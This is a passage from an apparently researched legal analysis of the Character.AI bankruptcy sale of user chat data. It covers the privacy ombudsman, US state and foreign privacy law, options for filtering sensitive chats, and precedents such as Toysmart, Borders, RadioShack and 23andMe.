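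The seven-day minimum is short for this kind of work. Crowell & Moring point out that it sets only the deadline for appointing the ombudsman, not the length of the review. An ombudsman who started seven days before a hearing would have a week to read the contract, the data list and several years of policies, and to question both the seller and the buyer. She would probably rely on the company's own description of its data.

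### How Character.AI came to have an ombudsman

The US Trustee asked for an ombudsman on 27 October, arguing that the judge could not approve any sale of customer data without one. Character Technologies replied the same day that the law did not require an ombudsman because the company's policy allowed the sale, and that it was too short of cash for a much longer process. But it offered to consent to an appointment "under appropriate circumstances", according to Bot Mutiny.

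Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia backed the Trustee, Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge did not order the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, but he "strongly" encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, which cites the legal news service MLex.

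His caution made some sense at the time, because Disney was the only named bidder and even the US Trustee thought Disney's bid did not appear to include personal information. That changed on 14 November, when the company chose Smirks and Pangs.

The judge approved the ombudsman's appointment on 17 November. Sullivan (2026), in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*, reported that the judge had two proposed orders and chose the company's, which gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states wanted.

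The ombudsman's appointment is poor evidence of how Judge Shannon reads Character.AI's policy. According to Crowell & Moring, the appointment was subject to the company's consent. A company can consent to an ombudsman without admitting that its policy prohibited the sale, and a judge can appoint one without deciding whether it did. Crowell & Moring cite the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency platform Celsius, where the court appointed an ombudsman without a clear privacy violation.

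Public accounts of the order don't make clear what the states lost. According to Crowell & Moring, the ombudsman must check that a sale of sensitive content complies with the privacy policy, users' opt-outs and the law, and must report on possible privacy losses and ways to reduce them. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, described a wider review, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) summarises as covering any sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive information, or AI-related assets and platform operations.

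If Jackson is right, the ombudsman can examine models trained on the chats even under the narrower order, and the states lost little. But he belongs to the coalition that pushed for her appointment, so he had a reason to present it as a success. The narrower scope would hurt users most if it kept her from examining the models.

The US Trustee named Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November, according to the list of court filings published with Jones's article. Thomson is a lawyer who has been an ombudsman in other bankruptcies. She had 19 days before the hearing on 7 December, nearly three times the legal minimum. But the company didn't announce the winning bid until 2 December, which left her five days, including a weekend, to study the final terms. She and the states requested a seven-day delay, which would give her twelve days.

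Jackson said she would file reports before the company sold any assets. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly reported any findings from her. Her earlier objection to the secret backer and her request for more time don't show whether she will support the sale. Her report would normally appear on the public docket (case number 26-11603), although the judge could let her withhold confidential parts.

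### What the judge can do at the hearing

As of 5 December, Judge Shannon had not ruled on the sale, and the hearing was still due to start on Monday 7 December. He can approve the sale as written, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. He can also let Smirks and Pangs buy the platform without some or all of the chats, an option Infobae mentioned before the auction.

Bankruptcy judges usually defer to a debtor's business judgment on the commercial terms of a sale. They ask whether the debtor had a sound business reason for the deal, rather than whether they would have made the same one. They also look for proper notice, a fair price and good faith. Character Technologies was losing money, had failed to find a buyer before the bankruptcy, and more than doubled the cash price through the auction, so an objector would struggle to persuade the judge that the company should have held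 out for more.

The company can't use business judgment to settle the privacy questions, though. Managers may know what the platform is worth, but the court doesn't defer to them on what section 363(b)(1) means. Judges also tend to examine a deal more closely when the people who negotiated it stand to gain personally. That gives the states a reason to question the company about the job that the November agreement guaranteed its top lawyer.

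Judge Shannon seems most likely to approve the sale with conditions, since he has so far let it proceed after concessions. At the end of October he indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules. According to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, Disney kept a $700,000 fee, but the revised rules gave bidders more time and no longer treated silence as consent. He then ordered an ombudsman with the narrower role, and accepted Smirks and Pangs after it named its backer.

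Rijo found that the standard contract Character Technologies filed for bidders on 5 November contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in to the sale of their data. She also said that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer, but whether it does depends on the contract and the sale order.

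Very strict conditions could drive the buyer away. Under the standard contract, objections and investigations by attorneys general do not count as a "material adverse effect", the contract's term for a serious problem on the seller's side. If the final agreement kept that wording, Smirks and Pangs would find it hard to withdraw just because the states were fighting the sale. But if the court ordered every old chat removed, the buyer would no longer be getting what it had bid for, and would probably ask for a lower price or leave. At the hearing, the judge can ask the buyer's lawyers which conditions they would accept.

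Some critics want a delay of more than a week. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had a right to the data it used. These are reasonable questions, but nobody can say how long answering them would take, and the company is running out of money. Pausing the sale of the models alone would be hard because the characters can't reply without them.

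The seven-day delay is much easier to defend. At its old rate, the company would lose about $2 million in a week, or 8% of the cash price. The delay might not postpone the closing, since the 14-day hold could still end before 31 December. In that case, the extra week for the ombudsman would cost the estate little beyond legal fees.

An outright refusal is the least likely result. After one, the company could turn to its backup bidder, but the judge would face the same questions about the chats, perhaps with a lower price and less time. Without any buyer, the service would close. The judge could also approve Disney's licence, which includes no user data, and take longer to decide on the platform's sale.

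### How a finding of good faith limits an appeal

The states could appeal if they lose, but an appeal doesn't stop the sale by itself. Under section 363(m), if the buyer acted in good faith and the sale closes without a stay (a court order pausing it), a later reversal does not affect the sale's validity. This rule lets buyers pay full price without worrying that a court will later take the assets back. The states would therefore have to win a stay before the closing.

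A court deciding on a stay considers how likely the appeal is to succeed and what harm each side would suffer. The states have a good argument about harm, because nobody can reliably get a chat back once a buyer has copied it. But the company can argue that a long delay would make the sale fall through. The court can also require whoever wants the stay to post a bond to compensate the estate if the appeal fails. With $24.7 million in cash at stake, the bond could be large.

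Character Technologies will therefore want the judge to find that Smirks and Pangs acted in good faith. The judge can't treat this finding as a formality in the Third Circuit. In 1986 the appeals court sent the sale of Abbotts Dairies, a bankrupt Pennsylvania milk company, back for further review because the bankruptcy judge had not made a finding on the buyer's good faith. The buyer had offered the dairy's chief executive a well-paid job, and the court was concerned that the two sides might have colluded.

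The states can compare that job with the one for Character.AI's top lawyer, but the comparison is limited. The dairy had rushed into an emergency deal that may have discouraged other bidders, while Character Technologies held an auction and got a much higher price.

In 2023 the US Supreme Court held, in a dispute over a lease at the Mall of America, that Section 363(m) does not take away a court's power to hear an appeal. The states could therefore continue their appeal after the sale closed, but they would have trouble undoing the sale or changing terms central to it.

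Opponents of the sale can most safely seek a stay during the 14-day hold. Companies that want to close a sale quickly often ask judges to waive the hold. If Judge Shannon agrees to do so, Character Technologies could hand over the chats before an appeals court has read any briefs.

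## Whether privacy law allows the transfer

The states' coalition filed its objection on 20 November 2026, when the deal still included children's accounts. The coalition argues that Character.AI is selling its platform with nearly all of its private data, and that state law forbids this without safeguards. Infobae says the filing is on the Colorado attorney general's website. California's attorney general announced the objection on 24 November. On 2 December, Character Technologies said that under-18 accounts would not be part of the sale. The coalition's arguments are now mostly about adults, whom privacy law protects less than children.

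### Whether a bankrupt company must obey state law

The coalition relies on section 959(b) of Title 28 of the US Code, which requires a debtor to "manage and operate" its property according to the valid laws of the state where the property is, as any other owner must. Athrappully reports that the states wrote, "Bankruptcy does not suspend the law that governs this protected data." On this view, if Character.AI could not lawfully have sold a woman's chats about her eating disorder before it filed for bankruptcy, it cannot sell them now.

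The states are clearly right about the weeks when the company keeps the app open and, for example, still has to answer deletion requests. It is less clear that selling the whole business counts as managing and operating it. Some courts have applied the section only to debtors that are running a business, not to those selling off their assets, and Character Technologies can argue that Section 363 governs the sale.

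The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in a 1986 case about Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil company. Its trustee wanted to abandon sites that held toxic oil. The court wrote that section 959(b) did not directly apply to abandoning property, but treated it as evidence that Congress had not meant bankruptcy law to override every state law that limits a trustee. The court did not let the trustee abandon the oil in violation of state laws that protected public health and safety.

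The company can cite that ruling to argue that a sale, like an abandonment, falls outside the wording of the section. The states can in turn cite it to argue that state law limits the sale anyway, though they would have to persuade Judge Shannon that a loss of privacy is serious enough to compare with an oil leak.

Section 363(l) of the Bankruptcy Code also gives the states some support. It lets a debtor sell property despite certain laws and contract terms that would take the property away because the debtor is insolvent. Congress would hardly have needed that rule if every bankruptcy sale already overrode state law. The rule does not override privacy laws, because they don't depend on insolvency. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the 23andMe bankruptcy discusses section 959(b) separately from whether federal law overrides state limits on transferring personal data, and Judge Shannon may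 do the same.

The phrase about the property's location is also hard to apply. A user in Ohio may have talked to software run by a California company on a server in a third state. To rely on the phrase, the states need the property to count as located where the user lives. Even if it does not, their privacy laws apply to companies that serve their residents, so those laws would still bind Character Technologies unless the Bankruptcy Code overrides them.

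Section 959(b) therefore matters less than its place in the objection suggests. Even if the states win this argument, they will have shown only that the company must obey state law, and they will still have to find a law that forbids the transfer.

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is a federal law, so it binds a debtor even without section 959(b). It requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The act applies to companies whose services are directed to children and to other companies that actually know a user is under 13. State attorneys general can enforce it in federal court.

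Giving a buyer the database looks like a disclosure. The act defines disclosure as releasing a child's identifiable information for any purpose, except to someone who only supports the service's internal operations. A hosting company fits that exception, but a new owner that can use the chats for its own purposes probably does not.

The company can now reply that if it transfers no accounts of people under 18, it transfers none belonging to children under 13, provided it can identify them. It can add that it offered the service only to people aged 13 and over, so it did not know about any younger children who lied about their age.

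That second reply fails if the service was directed to children, because the company's knowledge then matters much less. The Federal Trade Commission considers, among other things, whether a service uses animated characters and who its actual audience is. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters. A chatbot of a cartoon princess would appeal to eight-year-olds. But the service also offered chatbots that acted as romantic partners and language tutors, so a court might well treat it as a general-audience service that some children used.

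The company's own estimates of its users' ages could also count against it. In October, 40 attorneys general told the court that the company stores users' "declared and inferred ages", the National Law Review reports. Suppose a girl entered a birth year that made her 26, but the company's software estimated that she was 11. If the company went by the birth year and sold her chats, it would struggle to say it had no idea she was a child.

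The act never protected most of the minors, since most of the 2.1 million people who gave an age under 18 presumably gave one between 13 and 17. A 14-year-old who told a character about her suicidal thoughts would have had to rely on state law. The company has gone further than the federal act requires by leaving out everyone under 18.

The act also affects accounts that are not sold. Amended rules, which companies had to follow by 22 April 2026, prohibit keeping children's information indefinitely. Character Technologies must therefore eventually delete any of this information that the lawsuits don't require it to keep.

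### State limits on selling sensitive data

The Oregon Attorney General argues that state privacy laws limit sales of personal information unless people understand which categories a company could sell and have a chance to refuse. Character.AI gave users an opt-out link, but many would not have understood from its general wording that their conversations could be sold.

The problem for the states is how these laws define a sale. IBTimes UK names the California Consumer Privacy Act as one of the laws in the coalition's argument. Under that act, a business does not "sell" information by transferring it as an asset in a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or other deal that gives another company control of all or part of the business. Colorado and Connecticut, which also joined the objection, have similar exceptions. Maryland bans sales of sensitive data outright, but its definition of a sale also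 excludes such transfers.

These exceptions are sensible, because without them a shop with a loyalty scheme would have to treat every customer record as a separate sale when it sold its business. They also make the company's statement that it is not selling to "a data buyer" look more carefully chosen, since they cover a buyer that takes over a business but would not cover a company that wants only the chats.

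If the exceptions apply, an opt-out from sales does not keep a user's chats out of this deal. The judge could still honour the opt-outs, but most of these laws do not require him to.

The states have two ways around the exceptions. One is to argue that the buyer has not met the exceptions' conditions. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, requires a company to get a person's signed authorisation, naming the buyer, before selling her health data. It makes an exception for bankruptcies, but the buyer must comply with the act's other duties. One of these is to honour deletion requests, which the November agreement did not require Smirks and Pangs to do. The buyer could answer this objection fairly easily by promising in the sale order to follow the act.

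Washington's law is useful because it covers companies that are not healthcare providers. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, protects records held by doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors. A chatbot presented as a therapist is none of these, so a user's chats with it have less federal protection than her conversations with a human therapist.

The other way around the exceptions to the definition of a sale looks stronger. Several states require consent before a company processes sensitive data, whether or not it sells any. Processing includes storing and disclosing data. In Colorado and Connecticut, sensitive data includes information about health conditions and sex life, and accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The box that Character.AI users ticked at sign-up would therefore not be enough.

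Character Technologies can reply that these laws generally let a company process data to provide a service someone has asked for. A woman who tells a character about her bulimia presumably wants its answers to take this into account. If she keeps using the app after the closing, Smirks and Pangs needs the chat for the same reason. This argument is good for active users, but it doesn't work for a man who last logged in two years ago, because he is not asking for any service.

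The states' case is uneven even where they have modern privacy laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, partly under a privacy act that had taken effect a week earlier, according to Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI*. Most of the stored chats were written before the act took effect. According to Newsbeast, Melissa Jacoby, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, says that US authorities have limited power to intervene without stricter privacy laws.

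### Selling after a promise not to sell

The coalition's fourth argument is that Character.AI told users it would not sell their personal information and is now selling it. This argument could protect the most people because every state bans deceptive business practices, even states with no general privacy law.

A vague privacy policy helps Character Technologies under the Bankruptcy Code, but it may not help against a claim of deception. A court deciding whether a statement was deceptive usually asks what a reasonable consumer would have understood it to mean and whether it would have affected her choices. If most people took "we do not sell your personal information" to cover their chats, a court may find the statement deceptive despite a clause about asset sales on another page.

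The company has a good defence for its earlier years. A business can honestly say that it doesn't sell data, then run out of money and have to sell it. The sale breaks the promise, but the business did not necessarily deceive anyone by making it.

This defence is weaker for chats from July 2026 onward if, as the US Trustee says, the company was already trying to sell its assets by then. When people confided in the characters after that, the company was still telling them that it did not sell their information. The states could reasonably ask for stronger protection for those chats, although older ones may be just as private.

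The states can also argue that the transfer is unfair, even if nobody lied. Under the federal test, which many states follow in some form, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The value of keeping the service open is therefore part of the test. Tom's Guide describes users who have built elaborate fictional worlds and notes that a downloaded chat may not preserve how a character behaves, so closing the platform would be a real loss to them.

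But the benefit goes to people who want to continue. It could justify moving their chats without justifying the transfer of everyone else's.

Even a successful deception claim might not stop the sale. Courts often deal with past deception through penalties and refunds, which a bankrupt company would pay, if at all, from the same limited pool of money as its other debts. States can still pursue cases in other courts, because bankruptcy's halt on lawsuits does not stop a government from enforcing its consumer protection laws. It does stop the government from collecting a money judgment. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over chatbots that pretended to be doctors. But states need a court order before the sale closes to prevent the transfer of the chats.

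### What the states want

The coalition wants the judge to reject the sale terms outright. If he approves a sale, the states want him to add conditions that protect users and to exclude the three categories of sensitive chats: sexual content involving minors, medical or mental health disclosures, and self-harm, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. They also argue that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" in consumer protection and chatbot laws, an objection that would remain even if the company deleted every chat.

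The fallback request fits the law better than an outright refusal. None of the four arguments gives the judge much reason to stop the sale of the brand, the software or characters published for everyone to use. The consent argument, which seems to be the states' best one for adults, is specifically about sensitive data.

### How to find the sensitive chats

According to the attorneys general's October notice, Character.AI already analyses users' ages and their emotional and health-related disclosures. It also has risk scores for users it flagged. To find chats that contain health information, it could start with this data and with characters that call themselves therapists or physicians, but these shortcuts would miss a user who mentions his depression to a fantasy character.

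To find such chats, the company would need software that scans every chat. Searching for words such as "suicide" would cost little, but it would flag murder mysteries and miss people who say they don't want to wake up tomorrow. A language model could use the context and would make fewer of these mistakes.

The computing would probably be affordable. If the 18.9 million US accounts with an adult age contain 20,000 words each, they hold 378 billion words, or about 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Companies already offered small models at 10 cents per million tokens in 2025. At that price, processing all the text once would cost about $50,000. If the accounts held ten times as much text, it would cost about $500,000, or 2% of the cash price.

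Accuracy is a bigger problem. Take a million chats, of which 30,000 belong in one of the three categories. If a model catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the results look like this:

| | Sensitive chats | Other chats |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and held back | 28,500 | 19,400 |
| Not flagged and sent to the buyer | 1,500 | 950,600 |

About two in five of the flagged chats would be harmless. Even if each of the 18.9 million accounts had just one chat, the buyer would get about 28,000 sensitive ones. The real number of chats is surely much higher. The company could set the model to flag more chats, which would let fewer sensitive ones through but take more harmless ones away from their users.

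Somebody independent should check the results. The privacy ombudsman could have reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged chats for missed disclosures. In this example, they would find about five. If they found none, she could be roughly 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged chats contained one. The reviewers would be reading strangers' private conversations, so the sample should be no larger than necessary and should not include names.

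The judge would also have to decide how much to remove. If a user mentions her antidepressants once in a two-year conversation, the company could delete only that message, but the character's reply ("I'm sorry the pills make you so tired") would still reveal that she takes them. Deleting the whole conversation would be safer but would erase two years of her history. The least harmful solution may be to have an independent custodian hold the flagged chats and release each one only if its user asks for it. Mistakes in flagging would then matter less, because an adult could recover, for example, a murder mystery that the software had misclassified as a confession.

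Sorting the old chats would take time the company may not have, but the parties could still close the sale on schedule if the order kept all of those chats locked until the sorting was finished.

### What leaving out the under-18 accounts settles

The company's concession answers much of the case about children and very little of the case about adults.

| Objection | After the under-18 accounts are left out |
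|---|---|
| No parental consent for children under 13 | Met, except for children the company fails to identify |
| Sexual chats involving minors | Mostly met, but some may be in accounts with a false adult age |
| Medical and mental health disclosures | Remains for adults |
| Self-harm, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders | Remains for adults |
| State limits on sales and on processing sensitive data | Remains, though the bankruptcy exceptions weaken the part about sales |
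| A sale after a promise not to sell | Remains |
| No duty in the contract to honour deletions and opt-outs | Remains, unless the parties have changed the November terms |
| No safeguards on the platform itself | Remains |
| Undisclosed ownership | Unaffected; the naming of Octave answered part of it |

The judge may feel less pressure to act on behalf of adults now that the sale excludes the most shocking examples, but a 40-year-old's account of her suicide attempt is just as private as it was in November.

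### Users outside the United States

The coalition represents American states, not users in other countries, who may own more than half of the accounts. CNA mentions investigations of the company by international regulators, but public reports of the sale do not mention any foreign regulator asking Judge Shannon to impose conditions.

European law is stricter about these chats than US law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that offer their services to people in the EU, but it does not automatically forbid a transfer in a bankruptcy. For ordinary data such as an email address, a buyer may be able to justify the transfer by its legitimate interest in continuing the business, if that interest outweighs the user's interests.

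That basis is not enough for data about health, sex life, religion or political opinions, which normally requires explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. None of the exceptions obviously fits a sale. Germany's data protection authorities have said in guidance on asset sales that a buyer can receive such data only with the customer's consent. Cotidianul says the buyer has to respect only the original privacy policy, which understates the buyer's obligations for chats that contain such data.

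Explicit consent has to be a clear statement agreeing to a particular use. Character Technologies could argue that European users consented when they typed the information, but a Frenchwoman who tells a character about her miscarriage has agreed, at most, to let that service process what she wrote. It is hard to see how she has agreed to its transfer to a company that did not exist until November 2026.

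Smirks and Pangs would also have to tell European users who it is and what it plans to do with their data, generally within a month of receiving it. Users could then object or ask for deletion. The maximum fine for a violation is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a fine could be nearly as much as the purchase price.

The UK kept largely the same rules after it left the EU, including the extra protection for health data. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises organisations that take over data in a merger or insolvency to check why the seller collected it and to tell people about the change.

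In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. A buyer that wants to keep its European customers has to take the risk of similar action seriously, but European regulators would find it much harder to enforce the law against one that leaves Europe and keeps the old chats on American servers.

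Indian users are in a weaker position for now. India passed a data protection act in 2023, but most companies' duties under it begin only in May 2027, according to the timetable the government published in November 2025. That is more than four months after the sale is expected to close. Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the Indian organisation IT for Change, argues that Indian law should require notice before a transfer so that users can delete their data, Infobae reports.

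Even when it is fully in force, the Indian act may not require that. It exempts some processing necessary for a merger or business transfer that a court or other competent authority has approved. It isn't clear whether approval by an American bankruptcy court would count. Smirks and Pangs would still have to follow the act in anything it did with Indian users' chats after the duties began. It would have to send a notice to people who had consented under the old rules, but by then it would have had the chats for months.

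Kenya's Data Protection Act has applied since 2019 and covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya. Brenda Obuya, an official in the country's digital economy ministry, said that an AI platform is not exempt just because it operates online or belongs to a foreign company, according to Infobae. The act requires consent and proof of safeguards before a company processes sensitive data outside Kenya. Its definition of sensitive data includes a person's health, marital status and the names of close relatives, so it covers much of what people tell a chatbot.

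The Kenyan rule is strict, but the penalty for breaking it is small. The regulator can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. Smirks and Pangs could treat that as a minor expense. Kenya can also order a company to change what it does, though it may struggle to enforce the order against a buyer with no office or staff there.

A Delaware sale order cannot settle these questions. US law gives the bankruptcy court control over the debtor's property wherever it is, so the order can make Smirks and Pangs the owner of a German user's chats as far as American courts are concerned. But it does not give the company permission to use them under German law.

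Foreign law might still matter in Judge Shannon's court. The stricter test in section 363(b)(1) refers to violations of "applicable nonbankruptcy law", and the Code does not limit that phrase to American law. However, someone would have to make this argument, and few users abroad will hire a Delaware lawyer to do so.

The ombudsman could raise it for them. She could recommend that the company hold back European and British chats until their users agree to the transfer, and that the buyer follow the privacy law of each user's country. Character.AI could use IP addresses to sort most accounts by country, though it would misplace people who were travelling or hiding their location. The simplest solution would be to hold back every user's chats until that user agrees, because the company would not need to work out where anyone lives.

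## How earlier bankruptcy sales treated customer data

American bankruptcy courts have handled sales of customer data since at least 2000, and most of the well-known cases ended in a compromise. The buyer got some or all of the data but accepted limits that were not in its first offer. Judge Shannon approved one of these compromises himself, in the RadioShack case. None of the earlier sales involved data quite like Character.AI's chats. The closest cases are those of 23andMe, which held people's DNA, and Spirit Airlines, which held decades of its employees' messages.

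### Toysmart and the origin of the statute

Toysmart was an online toy shop, 60% owned by a Disney subsidiary, that ran out of money in 2000. Since September 1999, it had told customers in its privacy policy that it would never share their information with third parties. It then tried to sell its customer database along with everything else it owned. The database held names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences and family profiles, including children's names and birth dates.

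The Federal Trade Commission sued Toysmart on 10 July 2000. It asked the court to declare that giving the customer lists to any third party would break the law, according to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*. Later that month, it agreed to a settlement that let Toysmart sell the data, but only with the whole website and only to a company in a related market that agreed to take over its duties to customers, according to the FTC's announcement. The buyer had to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' active consent before using old data in new ways. If the court did not approve such a sale or a reorganisation within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data.

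The commissioners voted three to two to accept this. Swindle voted against any sale because "'never' really means never". The other dissenter, Sheila Anthony, thought a buyer's resemblance to Toysmart was a poor substitute for asking the customers. Her objection also applies to Character.AI, which stresses that Smirks and Pangs will keep running the same service. Users may like the service and still not want a particular investment fund to own their chats.

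The bankruptcy judge, Carol Kenner, let Toysmart withdraw the database from the sale. She said she probably wouldn't have allowed the company to sell it anyway, according to E-Commerce Times' *Toysmart Will Not Sell Customer Names… For Now*. In January 2001 the Disney subsidiary Buena Vista Internet Group agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001, *FTC vs. Toysmart*). Toysmart's lawyers had to keep the list until the creditors' claims were satisfied and then destroy it, without giving it to Disney.

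The creditors were paid and no buyer got the data, probably the best result for privacy in any of these cases. But that result depended on a rich shareholder with a reputation to protect. Nobody has publicly offered to buy out Character.AI's chats in this way, and judging by Smirks and Pangs' bid, it would cost far more than $50,000.

The dispute led Congress to add the exception for personal information to the Bankruptcy Code in 2005. Congress still treated a company's promise as important, but it did not require the buyer to be in the same business or customers to consent to new uses. The statute gave companies a reason to stop writing "never" in their privacy policies and to add a clause about selling the business.

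### Borders and the two privacy policies

Borders, a chain of bookshops, added such a clause on 27 May 2008. Its earlier policies allowed it to disclose personal information to third parties only with customers' express consent. Under the new policy, customer information would be one of the assets transferred if somebody acquired Borders or all its assets.

When Borders went bankrupt in 2011, its marketing database covered about 48 million people. It had email addresses for nearly all of them and phone numbers for 41 million. For members of the loyalty scheme, it could also list the books and films they had bought. Barnes & Noble, a rival bookseller, won the database, the trademarks and other intellectual property for $13.9 million, or at most 29 cents for each person in the database.

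The ombudsman, Baxter (2011), argued in *Report of Michael St. Patrick Baxter, Consumer Privacy Ombudsman* that Borders had more than one privacy policy in effect on the day it filed for bankruptcy. Borders had posted the 2008 version on its websites but had not otherwise told customers about the change or asked them to accept it for information the company already held. He therefore concluded that the earlier promise still covered information collected before the change.

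Barnes & Noble answered that the statute applies only to the policy in effect on the filing date. That is the more natural reading, even though it lets a company drop an old promise before it files. If Judge Shannon followed Baxter, he would have to sort Character.AI's chats by date and compare each group with the policy of the time. Sorting them may not change much for recent chats, because the August 2025 policy had the clause about asset sales. It could matter for people who left in 2023, if the policy they saw contained stronger promises.

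Baxter recommended letting Barnes & Noble have the data collected after May 2008 if it kept terms at least as protective as Borders' policy, respected earlier opt-outs from marketing, secured the data, and destroyed what it had no business need for. For older data, he recommended that either Borders get customers' active consent to the transfer, or Barnes & Noble keep the old terms and get active consent before making any material change to them. The second option would have given Barnes & Noble the older data without an opt-in to the transfer, though his advice is often remembered as requiring one.

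He was stricter about films because a 1988 federal law protects records of the videos people buy or rent. He said Borders could not transfer those records without the customer's written consent. The law gave a customer's DVD purchases stronger protection than most states now give a conversation with a chatbot "therapist".

Barnes & Noble (2011) told the court that carrying out all the recommendations "would destroy the value of the transaction". It thought hardly anyone would answer a request from a bookseller that had closed, and that keeping several privacy policies for different purchases would be impractical. But it accepted most of the conditions on newer data and was willing to offer an opt-out to some older customers. It wanted to exclude the 31% of Borders' customers who were already its own.

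The buyer also complained that Borders had withheld the regulators' letters and the ombudsman's planned restrictions until after the auction, when the buyer had already set its price. The complaint was reasonable, but Smirks and Pangs would have more trouble making it, because the states published their conditions in October and filed their objection before the December auction. However, Smirks and Pangs bid without seeing the ombudsman's report, so it could still say it had not expected a particular condition.

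The Federal Trade Commission advised against selling Borders' customer data without consent or significant restrictions, according to Ad Law Access' *Privacy vs. Bankruptcy* (2011). The judge instead let customers opt out. Customers got an email and had 15 days to object, and the companies had to put notices on their websites and in *USA Today*, according to EPIC's *Bankrupt Borders Sells Customer Data to Barnes & Noble* (2011).

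Baxter also objected to the email. He complained that it did not tell customers how much information would move, according to Publishers Weekly, and that it read more like a generous gesture by Barnes & Noble than a court-ordered notice, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. An opt-out protects only people who understand that there is a transfer they can refuse. If Judge Shannon orders an opt-out, he or the ombudsman should approve the text of the notice, since an email headed "Your characters have a new home" could technically give notice while hiding the choice in its last paragraph.

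### RadioShack and the same judge

RadioShack, an electronics chain, went bankrupt in Delaware in February 2015. A company representative testified that it held personal information on 117 million people, according to Carlton Fields. RadioShack had promised customers in its policy that it would not sell this information. Texas objected that selling it would break that promise and violate state consumer law, and 37 other states raised similar concerns.

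The buyer, General Wireless, was a subsidiary of RadioShack's largest shareholder and had already bought 1,750 of the shops. Judge Shannon said he would not approve the sale of the data until he had enough assurance about privacy. RadioShack then agreed to mediation, led by the privacy ombudsman, with several attorneys general, and they reached a deal in nine hours, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Agreement Reached on Sale of Consumer Data in RadioShack Bankruptcy*.

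The deal required RadioShack to destroy most of the data and barred it from transferring phone numbers, dates of birth, social security numbers or card numbers to General Wireless (Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Agreement will Protect Consumer Data in RadioShack Bankruptcy Sale*). Of RadioShack's 8.5 million email addresses, General Wireless could keep only those of people who had asked for product information in the previous two years. It received seven of the 21 proposed fields of transaction data and had to follow RadioShack's policy against reselling customer data, according to SC Media's *RadioShack, state coalition reach terms on sale of customer data*. Customers could also opt out (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum Announces Agreement to Protect Consumer Privacy in RadioShack Case*, 2015).

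CNNMoney's *RadioShack sale protects most customer data* (2015) reported that the sale still went through for $26.2 million and also included RadioShack's brand and online business.

Judge Shannon's handling of a case eleven years earlier is the best evidence of what he may want in December 2026, though one case is not much to go on. He threatened to refuse approval to make the parties negotiate, then accepted what they agreed. A nine-hour negotiating session would fit easily into the week's delay that the states and the ombudsman have requested.

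The two-year limit would also suit Character.AI. The company could transfer the chats of people who had logged in since December 2024 and leave out the rest. A buyer that wants to run a chat service would lose few customers, and people who had forgotten about their accounts would not have to act to protect their chats.

The limit on fields would help much less. RadioShack could delete a column of phone numbers and be fairly sure they were gone, but a single chat message may contain a phone number, a diagnosis and a joke.

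General Wireless itself went bankrupt in March 2017, less than two years after the deal, so the data of customers who stayed on its list could be sold again. A ban on reselling therefore has to bind later owners too, especially if the present buyer is an investment fund that will want to sell.

### What 23andMe's customers understood

23andMe, which sold DNA tests by post, held the genetic data of about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Like the chats, genetic data can reveal an illness, and it contains a good deal of information about relatives who never gave their consent. It is worse in one respect, because people can't change their DNA the way they can delete an account.

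The company's written privacy policy was better than Character.AI's. By the time the company filed for bankruptcy, its policy mentioned that possibility and promised customers the same terms under a new owner.

The ombudsman, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, was still unconvinced. In a report of more than 200 pages, filed on 11 June 2025, he concluded that ordinary customers had very probably not realised what the policy allowed in a bankruptcy sale. Hashed & Salted, a law firm's privacy newsletter, sets out his reasons. The policy had not mentioned bankruptcy before June 2022. The company had updated it 22 times since 2007, and many customers rarely logged in, so they may not have seen the changes. The company had also made general promises about privacy that customers were much more likely to notice.

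Most of this applies even more strongly to Character.AI. Its policy still doesn't mention bankruptcy, most of its registered accounts appear to be inactive, and its own chatbots made the reassuring promises. If Lucy Thomson, the ombudsman in the present case, follows Richards's approach, she will probably find that typical Character.AI users did not understand either.

The newsletter calls his report a conclusion in search of supporting facts. It says he gave no evidence that an average customer would see a sale in bankruptcy as materially different from a merger, and did not address whether a buyer that kept all of 23andMe's promises would be acting consistently with the company's policies.

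The criticism about mergers is fair, but it doesn't show that customers understood the policy. Somebody who never read it would not have expected either kind of sale. The point about a buyer that keeps the promises is stronger, because most people care more about what happens to their data than about which company holds it. That point doesn't help Smirks and Pangs much, though, unless the company agrees to keep Character.AI's promises.

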